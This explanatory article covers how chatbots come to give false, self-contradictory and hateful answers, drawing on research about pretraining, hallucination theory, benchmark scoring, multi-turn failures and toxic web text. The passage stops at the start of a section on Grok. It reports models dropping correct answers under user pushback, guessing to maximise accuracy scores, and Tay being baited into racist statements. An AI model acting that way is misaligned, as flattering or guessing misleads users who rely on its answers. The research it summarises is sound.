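# False and hateful answers from chatbots: where they come from and how builders reduce them

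## How a chatbot is built from web text, and the three ways its answers fail

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers tune these parameters on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. Further training and some ordinary software turn the model into a chatbot.

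A chatbot's answers fail in three ways. It may state a falsehood as fact. It may contradict the user, a document it was given or its own earlier words. It may also produce hateful content, which attacks or demeans people for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. The best models of late 2026 are far more reliable than those of 2023, but none is free of these failures. Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon invented fewer answers than any other strong model on one November test of factual questions, but it still invented some (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, several models repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles on those claims.

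### From web text to a base model

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages. They add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and encyclopaedias. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that one published collection, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl. A token is a chunk of text, usually a whole word and sometimes part of one. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that such collections often contain a good deal of fabricated, outdated or biased material, which is hard to remove because the collections are so large. The collections also include nothing written after a certain date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its training text ended in September 2024.

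The first stage of training, pretraining, repeats one exercise trillions of times. The program takes a passage, hides everything after a certain point, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. Barolo's example is the phrase "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The program then reveals the real next token and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is −ln 0.08, about 2.5, if the token is "participants", and −ln 0.03, about 3.5, if it is "students". Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that penalty.

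That formula rewards likely text, whether or not the study found any such thing or even existed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise points out that statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false. An invented study counts as much as a real one, and an insult in a comment thread counts as much as a civil reply.

The likely continuation of a text is usually also true, which is why these models are useful. After "The capital of France is", nearly every page continues with "Paris". But the likely continuation can be false where few pages cover a subject, or where many pages repeat the same mistake. Cleaning up the text would not entirely solve this problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining pushes a model towards some falsehoods even when every sentence it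 learns from is correct.

Pretraining produces a base model. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls base models "completion machines". Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because many web pages follow one question with another. Barolo writes that base models also reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

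To produce text, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI researchers, including Adam Tauman Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

### From base model to assistant

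Fine-tuning is any later training that changes how the base model behaves. Developers usually start by assembling pairs of a request and a good reply, then train the model on them with the same next-token exercise as before. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, needed only about 13,000 such examples, by Barolo's account. Recent training sets are much larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the training recipe of the open model Olmo 3, lists 2.1 million examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

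Those pairs are used in the other kind of fine-tuning, which works by reward. In its classic form, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

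This training target is also only an approximation of what developers want. A person ranking answers can recognise a slur immediately but has to look up a date to check it, and an agreeable answer is pleasant to read whether or not it is right. Barolo describes how chatbots therefore tend to agree with the user's premises, which researchers call sycophancy. In mathematics and code, a program can check the result, so developers can reward correctness directly, but most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

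The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its work on Olmo 3, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then a shorter stage on long documents. The midtraining text already includes instructions and worked reasoning, so this base model is a little less raw than the name suggests. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version, the base model took about 47 days to train and fine-tuning took about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the total cost was $2.75 million, excluding the research that led up to it. Few organisations will repeat the base training, so most builders start with somebody else's base model and inherit whatever its text contained.

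### The software around the model

Suppose a town's tourist office wants a chatbot. It will rent a finished model and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and that visitors normally do not see. These instructions tell the model to answer questions about the town, be brief, and not guess opening times. The system prompt comes at the start of the context window, the text from which the model predicts its next token. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and only makes some continuations more likely than others, so the model can fail to follow it.

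Retrieval supplies information missing from the training text by fetching documents from a search engine or database and giving them to the model with the question. Barolo gives the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna. A model on its own can only produce a plausible forecast or reply that it has none. A model with tools can instead output a short structured request, which ordinary software carries out. The software pastes the result into the context window, and the model uses it to write the answer. Engineers use the term grounding for basing an answer on identified sources in this way, so that a reader can check it.

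The last component is the output filter, a separate classifier that checks a draft answer and can block or replace it. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, describes both filters and the hidden system prompt as guardrails that developers add to a finished model. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, also include a safeguard that screens what users type. They sort risks by the module in which each one arises. This is useful for fixing a chatbot, because two identical bad answers can have different causes and need different repairs.

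### False answers, contradictions and hateful content

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. For example, the tourist office's chatbot tells a visitor that the mosque on Mill Road opened in 1911, when it opened in 1974. In a real case, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The answers were a statistical method, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of them wrong. None of the chatbots abstained, meaning that none declined to answer or wrote "I don't know".

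Huang and colleagues separate getting a real thing wrong (Edison invented the telephone) from making a thing up (building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction). A checker can correct the claim about Edison with an encyclopaedia. The claim about the tiger is harder to check because no source discusses it, and a checker who finds nothing cannot be sure of having looked hard enough.

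A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with text already in the conversation. The tourist office's page lists mosque visits on Sundays; the chatbot, with that page in its context window, writes that visits are on Saturdays. It helps to ask which text the answer conflicts with:

- *The user's input.* In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a user who pastes in a passage about a friend named Hill and gets back a summary about Lucas.
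- *A supplied source.* A retrieved document places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to the mountains.
- *The model's own earlier words.* An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver and ends with Stern, the previous commissioner. Or a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

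A chatbot can also contradict what it said earlier in a conversation. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models dropped accurate answers about climate after users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). A chatbot should change its answer when a user makes a good correction, but these models went from true answers to false ones.

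A false answer conflicts with the facts, while an unfaithful one conflicts with the text the model had to work from. An answer can be either without being the other, as two examples in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) show. In the first, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, it answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful. In the second, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the model's training text.

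Bang and colleagues do not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination. That distinction is defensible for someone repairing a model, because the fix is newer information. But a person who asked for the city still gets a wrong answer, which qualifies as a hallucination under OpenAI's plainer definition ("plausible but false statements"). Many surveys, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), use "hallucination" for contradictions as well as false facts. Zhang and colleagues use "context-conflicting" when an answer contradicts the model's own earlier words, whereas Huang and colleagues use "context inconsistency" when it contradicts a supplied source. Hallucination results from two papers may therefore cover quite different things.

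An answer can be hateful without containing a factual error. Asked about the mosque, the chatbot advises visitors to keep away from Mill Road because Muslims are not decent people. That remark can't be checked against a timetable or encyclopaedia, so a check for accuracy can miss it. Telling hateful content from milder bias takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues give, as an example of bias, a model that describes a typical elementary school teacher as a patient, nurturing woman, which is a stereotype but hardly an attack. An answer can also be both false and hateful, as when a chatbot invents a crime figure about a religious group.

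### One question on its way through the system

A visitor asks a chatbot, "Can I look round the Mill Road mosque on Saturday?" The correct answer is no, because the mosque takes visitors only on Sunday afternoons.

An answer can first go wrong because of the web text, which was collected months or years earlier. Suppose it included an old directory page with Saturday hours and a local forum where people abused the congregation. Pretraining made the model more likely to produce both kinds of text. Only the company that trains the model can filter the training text. Filtering should work better on the forum, where the abuse is visible in the words, than on the directory page, which looks like any other.

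The next step, fine-tuning, can teach the model to abstain when it has no good basis for an answer, and to discuss a mosque without abuse. It can also make the model's answers worse if the people who ranked answers for training preferred a confident "yes" to an honest "I don't know".

When the question arrives, the software searches the tourist office's pages and may fetch the current one. Supplying the model with a source in this way, called grounding, can correct outdated knowledge, but only if the page is accurate. If the software fetches last year's page, the answer can match its source and still be false. If it fetches nothing, the model has only the old directory to rely on. Even with the right page in its context window, the model may write "Saturday", contradicting the page. Catching that error requires comparing the draft with the source.

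The output filter then checks the draft. A filter for hateful content would block a slur about the congregation but let through "Yes, on Saturdays from two to four", because that sentence contains nothing hateful.

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers "Sundays only", and the visitor replies that a friend went in last Saturday. The whole exchange goes back into the context window, and the model may give in, as the 15 models did on climate. The right page is still in the context window and there is no slur to block, so whether the model keeps its answer depends largely on what fine-tuning rewarded.

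## Why chatbots state falsehoods and contradict themselves

The fullest account of why language models state falsehoods is a paper by Kalai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026. It uses a theorem about pretraining to explain why base models produce falsehoods, and argues that fine-tuning has not eliminated them because of how developers score finished models. Contradictions need a different explanation, because the text that should have prevented them is usually already in the context window.

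### Sorting true statements from false ones

The goal of pretraining is for a language model to give each possible text roughly the probability it has in real writing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which does this reasonably well, from a limited amount of text, will produce falsehoods. Some language models never state falsehoods, such as a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, or one that copies out a random page of error-free training text. But these programs don't achieve the goal of pretraining.

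Their proof goes through a simpler task, which they call "is it valid". Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half come from the training text and are true, and the other half are random falsehoods. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier: look up the probability it gives to a statement, and mark the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem links the model's error rate, meaning the share of its output that is false, to the share of the pile that the classifier gets wrong:

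error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two comes from the classifier's two possible mistakes. Suppose first that it accepts a falsehood. Falsehoods share half of the pile equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The classifier accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces this falsehood at least twice as often as it occurs in the pile. Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the pile. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements and each has a tiny probability.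 Nearly all of that 10% is therefore false, so the model's error rate is again about twice the classifier's 5%.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, in which the share of the model's output above the threshold equals the share of real text above it. The gap between the two shares is δ, and pretraining tends to close it. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, training could still easily lower its average penalty by scaling those probabilities down a little. δ is exactly the slope of the penalty with respect to that scaling. Good pretraining therefore produces calibration, which, by the theorem, leads to errors.

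### The birthday example

The theorem is most informative about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. These facts are called singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen only once to measure what the model has missed. If a birdwatcher's last hundred sightings include twenty species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, there is about a 20% chance that another birthday statement from the same source would be about a person whose birthday the text never gave.

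Training gave the model no information about those people's birthdays. Because the model cannot depend on a date it never saw, Kalai and colleagues treat the true date as if it were chosen at random after training. No classifier can do better than a coin toss on such statements, so any classifier gets about half of the 20% wrong, or 10%. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 20%.

The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

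error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 18%. With one million examples, they subtract more than twelve points. The usual summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors on birthdays, is therefore approximately right only when the training set is very large.

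A model can get every singleton right and still make as many errors as the theorem requires. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once. For everyone else, it either abstains, as often as the training text does, or picks a random date. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, but all its errors concern people missing from the training text. The singletons only help to count these errors. Country capitals appear on thousands of pages, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate, and models do rarely get them wrong.

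In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested these relationships on models simple enough to control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is only half the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum share of false statements.

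They then fine-tuned small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one model, T5-Small, overconfident about those people and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. With GPT-2 models, late repetition made things worse, but early repetition reduced false statements by 8–10%. The results support the theoretical claim that a model can trade calibration for fewer falsehoods. They are weak grounds for using the method on a modern chatbot, because the effect depended so much on the model and the timing.

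### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the questions people ask resemble those in training. Real systems break all three, generally in ways that should produce more errors. Calibration is the assumption that matters most to a builder. Fine-tuning does not have to preserve the frequencies of web text. It can move probability from a guessed date to "I don't know", which makes δ large and the bound uninformative, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

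Several researchers cited in OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the Kalai paper, including Xu and colleagues (2024), make the stronger claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any computer, so a model that always answers will sometimes be wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

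The preprint offers a counterexample: a program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. Nobody would pay for such a chatbot, but the counterexample is sound. A model that outputs "I can't decrypt this message" has failed at the task without stating a falsehood. Every model will lack some answers, but it doesn't have to present guesses as facts. The counterexample doesn't settle the harder question of how much a broadly useful chatbot would have to leave unanswered to avoid falsehoods entirely.

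### Falsehoods with other causes

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, do not explain every kind of hallucination. Invented references have been one of the best-known kinds, yet few titles of books and articles should be singletons, because titles recur on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

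Counting letters gives a clearer case of poor representation. OpenAI's preprint reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so its input doesn't directly show the individual letters. A sister model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

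Older language models had a simpler version of this problem. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so its input is just "out of" whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two sentences are equally common and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

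Models also copy popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the web. The more often people repeat a myth there, the more likely a model is to produce it. Fine-tuning reduces some of these errors.

Other statements were true when someone wrote them but are now outdated, like the Saturday hours on the old directory page for the Mill Road mosque. An outdated fact may even appear on more pages than its replacement, because it has had years longer to spread.

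Finally, a question may differ from anything common in the training text. OpenAI's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The answer is neither, but a model that has seen many ordinary comparisons of feathers with lead may well choose the lead.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In most of these cases, fine-tuning could in principle teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' own tests discourage it. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing gives a higher average score than abstaining however little information the model has.

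The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini ranks higher because it answered 20.6% correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the rest. The hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, was 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that its lower score had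 come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

A scoring rule can remove this incentive by deducting L points for each wrong answer. Suppose a model's answer has probability c of being right. On average, answering earns c − L(1 − c) points and abstaining earns zero, so it pays to answer only when c is above a threshold t:

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 1/2. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

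Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question include its penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the question includes the penalty, a model can guess only when a guess is harmless.

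They tried this with four models on SimpleQA, together with a simple consistency check. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first; otherwise it abstained. The table gives average scores without the check and with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
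|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Without the check, Gemini was right on 71% of questions and scored 0.43, so it was wrong on 28%. With the check, it was right on 61% and wrong on 9%. The check removed about two-thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by ten points. A team that chose its models by accuracy would therefore reject the check. If the team instead applied and stated a penalty of 1, it would see the check raise the score from 0.46 to 0.55 and would keep it.

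The table also suggests that the penalty matters more than announcing it. The check improves every model's score in the second column, where the question mentions no penalty. Stating the penalty mainly helps the unchecked models. Grok 4's score, for example, rises from 0.02 to 0.22. The third column is not quite comparable with the others, because abstaining offers no benefit there and the researchers had the models choose the better of their two answers instead.

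Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

The paper explains the incentives better than it shows their effect, because it does not train the same model under two scoring rules to test whether scoring by accuracy causes guessing. Developers can evidently resist the pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy score. They can also reward abstention directly during fine-tuning, without changing the test.

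### Losing hold of earlier turns

*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that first says it cannot eat spicy food and later claims to eat it every day. A missing fact cannot explain a contradiction like this, because the earlier statement is still in the conversation when the model produces the later one.

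Long conversations make models less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that models could handle as single requests and split each one into pieces, which a simulated user revealed turn by turn. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user may mention the melting last. Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces back into one message, the models reached 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

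Some errors arise because models make too little use of information from the middle of a conversation. In one task, the user supplied new documents at each turn and asked for a summary with citations. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations pointed to documents from that turn, but only 8% pointed to documents from the second turn and 8% to those from the third. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn helped only modestly, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it received the full request at once.

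A more recent experiment separates forgetting an instruction from failing to follow it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing instruction, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, then continued the conversation with questions that invited longer answers. At a chosen turn, they split the conversation into two copies, asking the next question in one and asking the model to restate the instruction in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the instruction in the first copy, it could still restate it in the second.

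A longer context window or a better memory cannot fix a model's failure to follow an instruction it can already repeat. The average success rate fell only slightly during the conversations, from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 62.4% and accounted for most of the decline. Estimates of the differences between types of instruction are rough because each model had only 125 test points.

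*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models acknowledge a correction but still give an answer shaped by the interpretation it should have replaced. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop that Laban and colleagues found to a gap between what users mean and what they write, rather than to a lack of ability in the models. Rewriting users' messages as explicit instructions substantially reduced the drop. The two accounts are compatible, because a vague opening request can lead a model to make a wrong assumption that it then fails to abandon.

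### Giving way to a user who is wrong

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can make a model abandon a correct answer. In the climate test, all 15 models eventually gave way under repeated pressure, but models can also give way when a user merely suggests a different answer.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 models on medical questions. They first asked each model to choose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, they suggested another wrong answer at each later turn and asked whether it would switch. In a second version, they removed the correct answer, so the model should have kept choosing "None of the above", a form of abstention.

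Models abandoned correct abstentions more often than correct answers. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy was on average 16.4 percentage points lower than when models saw all the options at once, while correct abstentions were 32.4 points lower. Newer and larger models showed the same pattern. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy but 29.5 points of correct abstentions.

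After first declining to answer, the models often accepted incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate as correct ones, with rates as high as 50%. A model can therefore pass a single-question test of abstention and still fail when a user replies, "Could it be this, then?" The experiment forced models to choose from fixed options, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary conversation, where a model can explain its doubts or ask for more information.

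### Building on an earlier mistake

A model's own replies go back into its context window, so a mistake in an early reply can make later replies that agree with it more likely than replies that correct it. In the snowball problem, a model that answers before the melting is mentioned will calculate three hours. The correct answer is five, but when the melting is mentioned, the conversation already contains a confident answer of three.

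Laban and colleagues found that models scored much lower when they answered early in a conversation. On the mathematics and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the final fifth. The pattern held for nearly every model, though harder tasks might account for part of the difference.

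In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 conversations and used another model to flag turns that wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. It flagged 104 of 729 turns, and 27 of the flagged turns involved a false fact. In one coding example, a user asked to replace one method of analysis with another, but the model kept a setting that belonged only to the old method.

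To test whether the length of the conversation alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the flagged cases they retested in the three main categories reappeared, so length is an unlikely cause. But the replacement also removed the errors that could have carried over, which makes the result less surprising. In the mathematics tasks from Laban and colleagues, leaving out the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

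When a chatbot carries a mistake forward, it stays consistent with itself but contradicts the user or the facts. A test that scores only self-consistency would therefore miss the mistake, or even give it a higher score.

### When memory conflicts with a supplied text

A model answering from a document can draw on both the text in its context window and the patterns that pretraining left in its parameters. If the two disagree, nothing in next-token prediction requires the model to follow the document. A tourist office's chatbot is therefore more likely to wrongly give Saturday as a mosque's visiting day if dozens of old web pages in its training data listed Saturday, even when the correct page is in its context window.

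A model that always followed the document would repeat the document's errors. In the earlier example, the document placed the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model that relied on its memory gave the true city. The right answer depends on whether the user asks what the document says or where the event happened. A builder who wants the document to take priority has to make that clear to the model and then check that it complies.

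A chatbot can make things up even when it is given documents. In the summary task from Laban and colleagues, about 4% of the citations in the first turn pointed to documents the user had never provided. OpenAI's preprint points out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that scores only accuracy still rewards the model for guessing.

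## Why chatbots produce hateful content

Chatbots learn hateful language from hateful pages in their training text. Hostile text in the conversation, operator instructions that loosen restraint, or fine-tuning that shifts the model's character can then bring it out. Unlike most factual errors, such as a wrong birthday, hateful answers usually don't result from missing information. A model that can produce a slur can generally also explain, if asked, that the word is a slur. Better sources therefore do much less to reduce hateful answers than to reduce factual errors.

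### Hateful text in the training data

Estimates of how much of the web is hateful vary more than tenfold. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three detectors over about 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. A list of abusive terms flagged 6.4% of the pages, a neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.2%, and an older kind of statistical classifier flagged 4.0%. The detectors flagged similar shares of pages but different text. The word list caught racial slurs, while the statistical classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy. Many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Better-written pages contained hate too. The neural network flagged 5.8% of the pages in the third of the sample that a standard quality filter rated best.

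*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), reports a far smaller figure because it asked a narrower question. GPT-4o labelled three million pages from Common Crawl and two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb, separating pages that promote harm from "topical" pages that report or analyse it. Only 0.2–0.3% of pages promoted hate or violence, while 1.2–3.5% discussed them. The method found just 61% of the pages promoting hate or violence in a test set labelled by human experts, but correcting for the misses would still leave the share below 0.5%. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore probably comes from what each counted as hateful. The smaller figure is still a lot of text, since 0.2% of a billion pages is two million pages.

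*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration of how such text affects a base model. The researchers split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and gave the first halves to five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every first half. Perspective API, a widely used classifier, then scored each continuation for toxicity, estimating how likely people are to see it as rude, abusive or hateful. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

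About 77,000 of the openings were harmless by the same measure. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of these led to at least one toxic continuation. The openings that led every model to produce toxic text were often toxic themselves, but some were innocuous and ended in an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

A model can produce at least one toxic text in 25 tries even if it is rarely toxic. If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, a 50% chance of at least one in 25 means that 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 2.7%, or about one in 37. Most continuations were therefore fine, but one abusive reply in 37 would be too many for a public chatbot.

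Gehman and colleagues also looked for the source of the abuse in GPT-2's training text, where 4.3% of documents scored as toxic. In an open replica of that collection, at least 212,000 documents came from links shared in communities that Reddit had banned or restricted. These counts alone don't prove that the documents caused the abuse, but a further experiment gives strong evidence that they did. When the researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on toxic documents, the share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77%. When they used non-toxic documents instead, it fell to 23%.

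Later base models still produce hateful content. Mendu and colleagues tested six from 2024, in the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, on 10,376 openings taken from web pages. After harmless openings, about 1% of continuations promoted hate or violence. The figure was 7% for a category of openings that also included neutral discussion of harmful subjects, and 65% for openings that were already toxic. The 65% figure is hard to interpret because the labelling covered the opening and continuation together, so a hateful opening could count against the model even if the continuation was harmless. The 1% figure isn't comparable with the 2020 results because each model wrote only its most likely continuation.

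A model trained on hateful text occasionally produces abuse even when the prompt is ordinary. Fine-tuning makes this much rarer in a finished chatbot, so a sudden rise in abusive answers usually has an additional cause.

### Imitating the conversation

On the web, abusive comments tend to attract abusive replies. A model learns this pattern in pretraining, so hostile text in its context window makes a hostile answer more likely. In the experiment by Gehman and colleagues, toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation 82–90% of the time.

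One of the models tested, CTRL, had a setting that made it write in the style of Wikipedia. With no opening text, this version was considerably less toxic than the others. But it produced toxic text for 44% of harmless openings taken from the wider web, nearly as often as GPT-2. A model set to write in a harmless style can evidently still produce toxic text when someone else writes the opening.

When a chatbot is abusive because it is imitating hostile text, the abuse appears mostly in hostile threads or in answers for which the software has retrieved hostile posts. A builder can test for this by deleting the hostile text and running the same question again.

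Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, was an early public example. In less than 24 hours, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down and apologised, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A system that builds its replies from what strangers write in public gives those strangers some control over what it says. Tay predates the large language models behind today's chatbots, so this weakness isn't unique to them.

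### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. xAI blamed two of Grok's failures in 2025 on its instructions. Changing a system prompt takes little effort and affects every conversation at once, so any problems the change causes tend to start and stop abruptly.

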